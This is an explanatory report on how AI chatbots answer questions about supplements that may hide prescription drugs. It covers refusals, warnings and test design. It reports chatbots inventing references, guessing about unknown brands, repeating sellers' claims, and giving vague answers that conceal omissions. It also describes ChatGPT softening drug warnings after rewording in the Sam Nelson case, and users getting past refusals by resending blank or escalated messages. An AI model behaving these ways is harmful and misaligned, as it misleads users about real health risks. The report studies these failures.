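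The test would also need questions about ordinary products such as vitamin C. Otherwise, an assistant that warned about hidden drugs in every reply, even those about multivitamins, would get a perfect score. Suppose one assistant gives this warning in 90 of 100 replies about sexual enhancement pills and 80 of 100 about vitamins, while another gives it in 80 of 100 about the pills and 5 of 100 about vitamins. The second assistant is better because users can learn from its warnings which products are risky.

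Testers should ask each question several times, because a model's replies vary, and should ask it with and without web search. Some questions should mention nitroglycerin, to see whether the assistant connects it with a pill whose label lists only herbs.

### Are the references real?

The links and journal titles that make an answer look well researched may be invented. No chatbot in the *BMJ Open* audit produced a complete and accurate reference list for any prompt, according to *When AI gets health questions wrong*, an account by Jeukendrup, one of the researchers.

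Some newer models still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found in 2026 that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references about the skin condition were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which at least avoids false ones. But *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links, and the chatbots it tested cited reputable bodies such as the World Health Organization. Reliable pages about vaccines are plentiful and easy to find, which probably helped.

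A real link may still lead to a poor source. In the Copilot study, Liu and colleagues classed 72.7% of 3,081 citations as unverified, and most of these led to blogs and other unregulated sites. They counted supplement makers' own websites as verified, and Copilot cited those 241 times, compared with 46 times for government websites. Counting the makers as unverified raises the share to just over 80%. In 54 of the 540 answers (10%), at least one cited page didn't support the claim Copilot cited it for.

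### Repeating what sellers claim

Web search creates a particular risk with tainted supplements. When a user asks about an obscure brand, the assistant searches for its name and is likely to find mostly the seller's own site, shop listings and reviews by people who earn a commission. Its summary can then repeat a claim such as "100% natural, no prescription drugs" without the advertisement around it, and the user may mistake the claim for an independent judgement.

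Liu and colleagues found that Copilot usually repeated claims from its sources without assessing them. Search engines can add to the problem. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of cancer information in Japan, notes that search engines rank pages by how often people visit them rather than by accuracy.

Honest reviews can mislead too, since buyers tend to praise a pill that works because of a hidden drug. An assistant that treats hundreds of positive reviews as evidence that a herbal product is good may be recommending a product that contains such a drug.

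Planting a false claim in chatbots' answers can take little effort. In 2024, researchers made up an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fake studies of it online, one of which even stated that the whole paper was made up. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that chatbots were citing the condition as real within weeks. A supplement company can profit from spreading a false claim and can pay for many more pages than the researchers put online.

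Current assistants may be better at judging sources than Copilot was in 2023, but no published study seems to have repeated the supplement test with them. An official-looking page could mislead even a careful assistant. For example, a company notice on FDA's website listed a tainted lot of Green Lumber as authentic.

### Guessing about an unknown brand

A different problem for assistants without web search is that their training data may not cover the product at all. Sellers constantly launch new brands, and training data can't include warnings published after it was collected. For example, FDA announced in 2026 that it had found sildenafil in Juicy AF, so a model trained only on text from 2025 or earlier could not have that information.

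When an AI assistant lacks information about a brand, it can decline to answer or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

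These rates apply only to the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers. But a model may know almost none of the answers about obscure supplement brands. If the models guessed as often as in the test when asked for the ingredients of 100 brands they didn't know, GPT-6.2 Astra would invent about 59 answers and Gemini 4 Argon about four. The real numbers could differ, because the test covers general facts rather than supplements.

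A model's medical score may be a poor guide to how often it guesses. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored almost the same on the *InclusionMed* index (48.9 and 49.1), but Claude's guessing rate on the Artificial Analysis test was about twelve times Gemini's.

An assistant may admit that it doesn't know the brand, but still assess the pill as if it contained only the herbs on the label. Judging by the Sacramento survey, it is usually wrong to assume that the label is complete for a single pill from a petrol station. A test that only checks whether the assistant recognises the brand would not catch this error.

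Web search can reduce guessing if it finds an FDA warning. If it finds only the seller's pages, the assistant may repeat the seller's advertising instead of inventing an answer. Instructing the model to say when it doesn't know avoids both errors, but the user still needs to know the risk for that type of product, which the assistant can estimate without knowing the brand.

### Does a curated database help?

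One remedy is to control which sources the model uses. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a chosen collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's instructions. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Copilot works similarly but draws on the open web.

*Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, published in July 2026, describes a system that Hou, Gubili and colleagues built from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's database on herbs and supplements. They compared it with nine general models on five questions about each of 26 supplements, including one on interactions with medicines. Three reviewers rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

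The retrieval system answered correctly in 24 of 26 cases (92.3%), compared with 16 (61.5%) for the best general models. All its answers were concise, compared with 17 of the best general model's. It gave complete answers in 22 cases, compared with 23 for the best general models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The retrieval system's advantage over current models is probably smaller, because the nine general models in the comparison were versions from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison also favoured the retrieval system, because Hou and colleagues wrote the questions in advance and chose supplements that the database covers well. They warn that the system could do worse on questions with vague or everyday wording. Their 26 supplements didn't include St John's wort, kratom or yohimbe, so they didn't test how well the system handles the most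 important interactions.

A database of herbs also can't solve the problem of hidden drugs. Even an accurate page on ginseng doesn't show what a seller has put in a capsule. To help with questions about tainted products, the database would have to include FDA's warnings, which name particular products, and surveys of how often each type of product contains a drug. Most tainted products have no FDA warning, so an assistant that relied on the warnings alone would find nothing about them and might wrongly treat them as safe.

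## What happens when an assistant refuses?

A refusal stops an assistant from giving wrong advice about a pill, but the user can still take the pill. Experiments show that people dislike refusals, and chat logs show that a refusal sometimes ends the conversation. Nobody seems to have followed users afterwards to find out where they looked next or whether they took the product.

### The case for refusing

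An assistant can't honestly call a capsule safe without examining it. In the Sacramento survey, most of the sexual enhancement products from small shops contained a hidden drug, so an assistant that called one safe would usually be wrong.

People can also mistake an answer for approval, which few would do with a refusal. Someone who asks whether a pill is safe and gets four paragraphs about ginseng may conclude that it is, even if the assistant never says so.

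A wrong answer may be fatal, for example if an assistant tells a man on nitroglycerin that his herbal pill is fine. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a lawsuit that alleges serious harm from a chatbot's advice and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

Some critics think general chatbots shouldn't answer health questions. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) quotes Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation. He sees "zero chance" that such models can ever be safe on these questions, because they learn from everything on the internet, true or false. He would allow only licensed products that use vetted information and don't answer when they lack it. The evidence doesn't justify his certainty, though the supplement studies suggest that the quality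 of a chatbot's sources matters a great deal.

These are good reasons for an assistant not to call the pill safe or suggest a dose, but much weaker reasons for refusing to discuss it. If the assistant doesn't know what is in the capsule, the user needs to hear that, because he may assume the label is complete.

### The case against refusing

The user can buy the pill without a prescription whether or not the assistant answers, and he may already have it. If he takes nitrates, a refusal does not warn him of the danger.

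A user who is refused an answer may also look for one somewhere worse. Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon argue in *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) that a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions "drives patients toward less reliable sources". They are writing about illegal drugs, and point out that US doctors can't prescribe the most restricted ones but may counsel patients who use them. Courts have also required doctors to warn about dangerous interactions with those drugs, they note. The argument is easier to make for supplements, since anyone can buy them legally.

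Etkin and Joralemon give no data on where people go after a refusal, so their claim is a prediction. It is plausible for tainted supplements, since the user may well end up on the seller's page or in a forum of satisfied customers.

Telling people to speak to their doctor may also fail those who came to a chatbot to avoid that conversation. Etkin and Joralemon report that harm-reduction organisations, which try to make drug use less dangerous, see people asking AI for information because they feel too stigmatised to ask a clinician. A man with erection problems may feel much the same about asking his doctor.

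A refusal is also ambiguous. If an assistant declines to discuss a sexual enhancement pill, the user can't tell whether the pill is dangerous or the company doesn't want its chatbot to talk about sex. He may reasonably guess the second and take the pill.

Refusing to answer prevents more harm than answering only if it stops more people from taking the supplement. Suppose 100 men on nitrates ask about a pill that contains sildenafil. The assistant answers, correctly warning 90 of them and wrongly reassuring 10. If half of the men it warns decide not to take the pill, answering stops 45 men from taking it. Refusing would prevent more harm only if it led more than 45 of the 100 not to take the pill.

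All of these numbers are invented. Researchers have estimated how often chatbots give unsafe answers, but nobody seems to have estimated how many people abandon a product because an assistant wouldn't discuss it.

### What people say about refusals

The most detailed experiment on users' opinions is Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each person rated eight chatbot replies. For each question, the participant imagined having either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The reply was one of five types:

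- A direct refusal declined without elaborating.
- An explained refusal declined and gave a reason.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave a vague or incomplete answer without saying that it was holding anything back.
- Full compliance answered the question completely.

Participants liked full answers best and direct refusals least. Partial compliance came second, and lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explained refusals and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusals. The imagined motive made almost no difference, so people preferred full answers even when playing someone who meant harm.

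Higher ratings don't justify giving partial answers of this kind about supplements, because the vague reply was designed to look cooperative while hiding that it left something out. For a sexual enhancement pill, it might say, "Many men use herbal products for sexual health, and their experiences vary." A user could find that reply pleasant and never learn about hidden sildenafil. The reply types that openly withheld something were more honest but got lower ratings.

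The study also measured only what people said they felt about prepared replies to single questions about offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. Participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how well they kept to their roles. Someone who has bought a pill and wants to know whether to take it tonight might react more strongly to a refusal, or might value an honest explanation more.

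Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one, show a similar dislike of refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes in which replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other replies. These users made a real choice between replies, but their votes don't show what people do after a refusal. The analysis also didn't adjust for differences between the requests chatbots refuse and the ones they answer.

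### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev measured how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Comparing what users did next in the two conversations gives a fair estimate of the effect of the refusal itself.

The data came from two large public collections of conversations with 15 models. Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, Kireyev couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

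Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. For a model called Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to about 3 points after adjusting for what they had asked.

The effect also depended on who was asking. A refusal by OpenAI's GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points among its general users but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to include more risky requests.

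Some people keep trying after a refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, many of whom appeared in the data repeatedly, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message makes the model try again, and the model often produced the content it had just refused to write. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request.

Repeating a request can work because of the same randomness that made the study possible. If a model refuses a question with probability *r* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts is:

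1 − *rⁿ*

If a model refuses a question 70% of the time, a user who asks three times has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one answer. Refusing most of the time may therefore do little to stop a determined user. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops interacting.

These results don't apply directly to questions about supplements. The models in Kireyev's study are old, the users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research platforms, and the study covered only messages that a moderation filter had marked as at least slightly risky. A worried question about a slimming pill is also quite different from an attempt to make a chatbot produce violent content.

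It is also unclear whether ending the conversation helps or harms the user. Someone who leaves after a refusal may phone a pharmacist, open the seller's website or swallow the pill, and the logs would look the same in each case. Staying isn't necessarily better, because a person who gets a clear warning has no need to send another message.

There is just as little evidence on what an assistant should do when someone rejects its advice to see a professional. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots with a scripted user who had suicidal thoughts and turned down each referral. The stakes are higher there than with supplements, and most developers have presumably worked harder on it, but the paper still concluded that the right response "remains an open question". Answering it would take experiments that measure whether people actually seek help.

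### The death of Sam Nelson

The best-documented case of someone who kept asking after a refusal is that of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died in California on May 31, 2025. According to the toxicology report, he died from a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom. His mother gave SFGATE 18 months of his ChatGPT logs, and the details below come from its account.

In November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would have a strong effect. He said he didn't want to overdose and there wasn't much information online. ChatGPT declined to give any guidance on using substances and told him to see a health professional. Eleven seconds later he replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

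Nelson kept asking about drugs, and ChatGPT's answers changed. In February 2025, it told him firmly that a high dose of Xanax wasn't safe with cannabis. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific advice on using both. Two weeks before his death, after a friend reported that Nelson had taken a huge overdose, it urged him to get emergency help. Later in the same conversation, he asked about blurred vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT told him it was probably a temporary side effect.

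Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer that question without discussing the dangers, and would have said the worry was justified.

On the night he died, Nelson asked whether Xanax would relieve nausea from kratom. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him not to take Xanax if he had taken other depressants such as alcohol, but it still suggested an amount of Xanax. Nelson had been drinking. He may also have taken 7-OH, the much stronger kratom-related drug, since he had begun the conversation by asking about it.

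His parents sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports their claim that he died after following the "exact medical advice" of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The complaint also says ChatGPT had at first refused to answer his drug questions. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers, demands that OpenAI pause its ChatGPT Health product until scientific testing and independent oversight show it is safe.

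Some public claims are stronger than the logs that SFGATE describes. In the press release, one of the lawyers says that ChatGPT didn't give "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". In the logs, it called the mix dangerous, though apparently not fatal. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported in September that Nelson's mother had testified in the US Congress that ChatGPT assured him the combination was safe. Its answer on the last night, at least, was more mixed.

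OpenAI called the death "a heartbreaking situation". It told CBS News, in *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that the product is no substitute for medical care, and that the company has continued to strengthen its safeguards. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on the family's claims. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, California has ordered multiple lawsuits over GPT-4o to be coordinated in San Francisco, where the family also filed.

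Continuing to refuse might have been better than what ChatGPT did later, which was to suggest amounts. But when it refused in 2023, the user had said he was trying to avoid an overdose, and ChatGPT didn't mention that kratom is most dangerous with alcohol, opioids or sedatives. The refusal also didn't stop him from using kratom or from asking again.

That information also might not have saved him. On the last night he had a warning about alcohol and Xanax in front of him, and he combined them with kratom anyway. By then he may have been too intoxicated to weigh the warning, and the suggested amount beside it may have made the danger seem manageable.

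The case most clearly supports a narrower rule. An assistant can decline to suggest a dose and still explain which combinations can stop a person's breathing. It also shouldn't drop a warning because the user rewords the question or asks not to hear it. In February, Nelson reworded the question and got a different answer, although the "moderate amount" could have been just as risky.

### What developers ask of their models

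The leading developers no longer treat refusal as the safe default for health questions. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, the models were meant to give people useful information on medical topics, be open about the limits of their knowledge, and suggest a professional where appropriate.

OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Its older training mostly taught a model to either help fully or refuse, depending on the request. "Safe completions", a method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, instead scores the reply, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can without giving harmful details. If someone asks how much of an unlabelled stimulant to take, a safe completion would leave out the dose but could still explain the risk to the heart.

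Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, says that excessive caution has real downsides. The version published in January 2026 suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the reply that is best for the whole group. By that reasoning, an assistant should answer when someone asks whether a "natural" erection pill is safe. If 1,000 people ask, nearly all of them presumably want to avoid harm, and a warning about hidden sildenafil gives the rest almost nothing they could misuse.

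*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each. The models failed to comply with 95% of the requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice, a category that includes medicine. Because all the requests were chosen to be harmful, the 47% doesn't show how often assistants refuse ordinary questions about supplements.

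When the models refused, they offered some substantive safer help 39% of the time, much as safe completions are meant to do. But in 70% of refusals they gave ethical reasons, often telling the user that the request was wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also apologised far less, in over 90% of refusals in early 2024 but at most 4% in early 2026. Li and colleagues didn't test how users react to this tone. It seems a poor fit for someone who has done nothing wrong and is already embarrassed to ask about a sex pill.

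SFGATE reports that the drug advice Nelson received broke OpenAI's rules, and that the company admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. An assistant that correctly warns about a supplement in its first reply may therefore give in by the twentieth, and a test that asks each question only once wouldn't detect the change.

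## Do neutral facts, disclaimers and warnings change what people do?

Surveys suggest that an assistant will mislead many people if it answers a question about a supplement without mentioning hidden drugs, because about half of Americans believe that the FDA checks supplements before sale. The standard disclaimer on labels does little to correct that belief. Specific warnings have changed choices in some experiments, but nobody seems to have tested whether a warning from an AI assistant stops anyone from taking a tainted pill.

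### The case for neutral information

Neutral information lets users learn what the evidence says about a product's ingredients and decide for themselves. It also avoids alarm over safe products. Many questions about supplements presumably concern ordinary vitamins and minerals, which seldom seem to contain hidden drugs. A woman whose doctor has told her to take iron could stop because of a warning meant for slimming pills.

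This is a good argument for answering a question about vitamin C neutrally, but a poor one for a single "herbal" pill from a petrol station, because most of those in the Sacramento survey contained a drug. A user can't choose whether to take sildenafil if he doesn't know the pill may contain it.

Silence can also mislead, because someone who asks whether a pill is safe expects to hear about any serious danger the assistant knows of. People read more into a supplement label than it states. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, randomly showed 4,403 US adults different versions of supplement labels. One product, "Viadin H", was made up, so people had only the label to go on. About 40% thought it would probably lower the risk of a heart attack when the label mentioned heart health or heart function, compared with about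 20% when it mentioned the brain or cognitive function. By law, such phrases may describe only how an ingredient affects the body's normal functioning, not promise to prevent a disease.

Some of that 20% probably reflects careless answering, because people also said the invented product would prevent cancer. But carelessness can't explain why the heart labels doubled the figure. The effect was smaller for fish oil, which most people already knew. Among people who didn't take fish oil, 56.0% of those who saw "supports heart health" expected it to prevent heart attacks, compared with 43.3% of those who saw no health claim. There was no significant difference among regular users.

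The experiment measured beliefs about benefits rather than safety, and it didn't measure whether anyone would buy the product. Still, an assistant that repeats a phrase like "traditionally used to support sexual health" may lead users to believe more than the words state.

### What people think happens before sale

About half of US adults wrongly thought that FDA reviews or tests all supplements before they go on sale, according to a Pew survey cited by USP, which runs the USP Verified programme. *47% of Americans Think Supplements Are FDA-Approved* (Rehfeldt, 2024) reports a 2024 survey for the supplement seller Amway, in which 47% thought FDA approves supplements before sale. A survey for Healing Works Foundation (2021) found that 52% of supplement users believed FDA had declared most supplements safe and effective. Pharmacy Times reports that about 32% of people in that survey thought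 a dangerous supplement would not be allowed on sale.

Some of these organisations benefit from the result. USP offers the testing that people wrongly assume has already happened, and Amway's survey also highlighted demand for traceable supplements. But Pew, which sells neither testing nor supplements, found about the same figure.

The wording of the survey question matters. *U.S. Voters Demand Action* (2025), from CHPA, a trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines and supplements, reports that 48% of voters correctly believed the government regulates supplements, but most consumers in the survey wrongly assumed it regulates them like medicines. In *Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*, a survey of US soldiers, 30.3% thought the government requires all supplements to be safe. This is partly true, since the law forbids unsafe supplements but doesn't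 make companies prove safety before selling most of them.

Beliefs about mixing supplements with medicines are more dangerous. *Differences in the Perception of Dietary Supplements* asked people whether taking a supplement with a medicine is safe "because it is food". Among those who took both, 38.2% agreed and 24.0% disagreed. A man who believes this and takes nitroglycerin has no reason to mention it when he asks about a herbal pill.

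We can't tell from these surveys how many people would change their minds about a pill if they knew what was in it. The surveys do suggest that people who get a neutral reply often already assume the pill contains what the label lists.

### The FDA disclaimer

US supplement labels often say in small print that "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and that the product isn't meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. This notice is about the seller's claims, not what is in the capsule, so someone who read and understood it still wouldn't learn that the product might contain sildenafil.

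Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a review of 11 studies, published in *Health Affairs*, which found that consumers mostly ignore the standard disclaimer. MM+M, a medical marketing trade publication, reports that people who saw the disclaimer rated a product's safety about the same as people who didn't. Many dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". FDA approval did make products seem safer, so people seem to care what FDA thinks, but the disclaimer doesn't get across that FDA hasn't checked them.

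In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Green and Armstrong (2012) found no evidence that consumers benefit from any disclaimer that governments require in advertisements. They also argue that telling people to avoid something often has the opposite effect. Their conclusion is too sweeping to apply to all disclaimers. In an older Federal Trade Commission study, reported in The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*, strongly worded disclaimers significantly changed how well proven a health claim seemed. The weak wording of the standard notice may therefore be part of its problem.

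The placement of a qualification probably matters too. One of the fish-oil labels in Assadourian and colleagues' study had a claim on the front that the product may reduce the risk of heart disease, and a note in smaller type on the back that the research wasn't conclusive. Even with that note, 60.3% of people who saw the label expected fish oil to prevent heart attacks, compared with 53.9% of those who saw no claim.

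AI assistants' version of the disclaimer is a closing line that advises the user to see a doctor. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's answers in the Japanese supplement test included a caution or advice of this kind. An advertising experiment in *Building trust and empowering informed decisions* (Zhao, Jin and Karinshak, 2023) suggests such a line can backfire. The researchers showed 124 students an advertisement for a probiotic supplement, with or without a line encouraging them to consult a health provider before buying. The line made students more likely to say they would ask a doctor, but it also raised their trust in the brand and their intention to buy.

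Perhaps the advice made the seller look responsible. The effect may not carry over to an assistant, which isn't selling the pill. The result also needs repeating, since each version was tested on about 31 students. But a reply that describes a pill's herbs pleasantly and ends with "check with your doctor first" closely resembles that advertisement.

A longer explanation can change what people believe. *An educational intervention improved knowledge of dietary supplements in college students* reports that the share of students who thought natural or herbal supplements were safe fell from 46.8% before a lecture to 19.1% after it. Some students may have given the answer the lecturer wanted, and the study had no comparison group of students who missed the lecture. Even so, the drop is much larger than any change the label disclaimer has produced, perhaps because a lecturer can give reasons.

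### A warning on slimming products

Researchers have rarely tested specific warnings, which name the harm, on the kinds of supplement that often contain hidden drugs. No trial on muscle-building supplements seems to measure what buyers do.

The closest experiment on weight loss is old, but it included sibutramine, which was then a legal prescription drug. In *Health Risks, Past Usage, and Intention to Use Weight Loss Products* (Whisenhunt, Williamson and colleagues, 2003), 88 women of normal weight looked at magazine advertisements for sibutramine, olestra (a fat substitute) and phenylpropanolamine (an appetite suppressant that FDA removed from the market soon afterwards). About half of the women worried a great deal about their body size and shape, and the others worried little.

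Each advertisement had nine extra words at the bottom. One version warned of side effects, which for sibutramine were high blood pressure, insomnia and constipation. Another promoted the product, and a third gave neutral information, such as where to find out more.

The warnings didn't strongly affect whether the women intended to use the products. The women who worried about their bodies were more willing to use them than the other women, even though they understood that the products could be harmful. They were also more likely to have used something like sibutramine before (20.0% compared with 4.7%).

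Only about 29 women saw each version, so the study was too small to rule out a modest effect from warnings. Assadourian and colleagues calculated that their own survey needed 388 people per group to reliably detect a 10-point difference. The smaller study used rating scales, and studies that do so can use fewer people, but 29 per group is still too few. The sibutramine warning was also mild, listing high blood pressure next to constipation and not mentioning heart attacks or strokes.

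### What makes a warning work?

Most of the evidence on what a warning should contain comes from studies of food and drink. An online trial with 2,202 US adolescents, cited in *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters v. control posters*, tested labels about the health risks of drinking too many sugary drinks. When asked to make a hypothetical choice, between 61% and 65% of those who saw a warning chose a sugary drink, compared with 77% of those who didn't. In the paper's own study, which measured actual purchases, Guatemalan adolescents bought fewer sugary drinks from school shops with warning posters than from shops with other posters.

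Naming the harm seems to help. The review *Experimental Studies of Front-of-Package Nutrient Warning Labels* describes an experiment that compared a warning about a product's sugar content with a warning about its effect on health. People in both groups intended to buy fewer sugary products, but the difference was statistically significant only for the health warning. Similarly, a man who reads "may contain undeclared ingredients" has to work out for himself what that could do to him, which he wouldn't have to do if he read "could make your blood pressure collapse."

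*Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior* (2024), a review of studies in young adults, found that warning labels improved choices in some experiments and made no difference in others.

Part of the reason may be that the product's own advertising draws attention away from the warning. *An experimental study of the effects of electronic cigarette warnings* (Mays, Smith and colleagues, 2016) found that warnings made e-cigarettes seem more harmful to 436 young non-smokers when the warnings were shown alone. When the warnings were inside an advertisement, people hardly noticed them and they made little difference. In a study of 404 German adolescents, warnings about sugar and caffeine also worked less well beside a picture of the product. This is a reason for an assistant not to put its warning after a long description of what the herbs are supposed to do.

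A warning can also name the people it applies to, but that alone may achieve little. *A Perspective on Age Restrictions and Other Harm Reduction Approaches* cites a study in which age-related warnings on highly caffeinated food and drinks didn't work on students aged 14 to 17. In some other cases, including video games, warning labels made products more appealing. Telling teenagers that a product is for adults may make them want it more. A warning to people who take nitrates is different because it gives them a medical reason to avoid the product and doesn't make it seem grown-up.

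A warning that includes a specific action tells people what to do about the risk. NutraIngredients-USA's *High schoolers exposed to nutritional education more likely to use third-party tested* (2024) reports that high-school athletes who took a short online course were significantly more likely to use independently tested supplements. According to the researchers, it helped the students to know where and how to find such products. A general warning such as "Be careful with supplements" would not have told them this.

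Giving people numbers has had mixed results in changing what they do. The review of age restrictions describes a study in which warnings told gamblers the true odds of winning, to correct their unrealistic hopes, but their gambling didn't change significantly.

A number can still help someone understand a risk if it is given as a natural frequency, which is a count of people, such as "14 in 1,000", instead of a percentage or ratio. In the trial of sibutramine, 11.4% of people on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 10.0% on placebo. Because 11.4 is 14% more than 10.0, an assistant could truthfully say that the risk was 14% higher. But a user could easily think this means the drug harms 14 in every 100 people. In natural frequencies, 114 of every 1,000 people on the drug had an event, compared with 100 of every 1,000 on placebo. The drug therefore harmed about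 14 in 1,000, a tenth of what the user might have thought.

A user who understands this may decide the risk is worth taking. The clearer number has still helped him make an informed decision, even though it hasn't changed what he does.

### Do people tire of warnings?

Users might stop paying attention if an assistant warned about hidden drugs in every answer, though the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. The same review of age restrictions concluded that consumers don't appear to become desensitised to multiple warnings. That work covered other products, and nobody seems to have tested the conclusion on people who ask a chatbot dozens of health questions a year.

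A better reason not to warn about everything is that the warning would no longer help users tell risky products from safe ones. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions. 100 are about sexual enhancement and slimming pills, and in 40 of those, the product contains a hidden drug. The other 900 are about vitamins and minerals, and in 9 of those, the product contains a hidden drug. If the assistant warns every time, only 49 of its 1,000 warnings (about 5%) are about a product with a hidden drug. If it warns only about sexual enhancement and slimming pills, 40 of its 100 warnings (40%) are.

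The selective assistant misses nine tainted products, but its users have good reason to take its warnings seriously.

### What happens when people use a chatbot for a medical decision?

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The chatbot may be the only source of advice these people have before they decide.

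*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the best-known trial of how well this works. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

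Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The knowledge got lost in two places:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
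| User's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss happened partly because users left out details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms.

The second loss happened after the model had suggested a relevant condition. At most about half of the users whose conversation contained one included it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were right, so their choices among the suggestions were hardly better than chance.

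The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

People asking about a supplement could leave out important information or overlook it in the answer. A man who asks about a "natural" pill may not mention that he takes nitroglycerin, and if the assistant lists ten possible interactions, he may not notice that one of them could kill him.

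In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case. The models in the study are also several generations old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but users will still forget to mention things.

A German trial avoided the first problem by giving ChatGPT the whole case description. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people how urgently someone with certain symptoms needed care, then showed them advice and asked again. ChatGPT's advice still made no difference, with 54.8% of decisions correct before it and 54.2% after. Advice from Ada, an app that asks about symptoms in a fixed way, raised the share from 53.2% to 64.5%.

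Software can therefore change people's health decisions, at least in an experiment. The reason ChatGPT failed is less clear. Its advice may not have been accurate enough, or people may not have known what to do with it. In the team's separate interviews with 24 people, some found too much information overwhelming, and some criticised generic answers.

### Asking before advising

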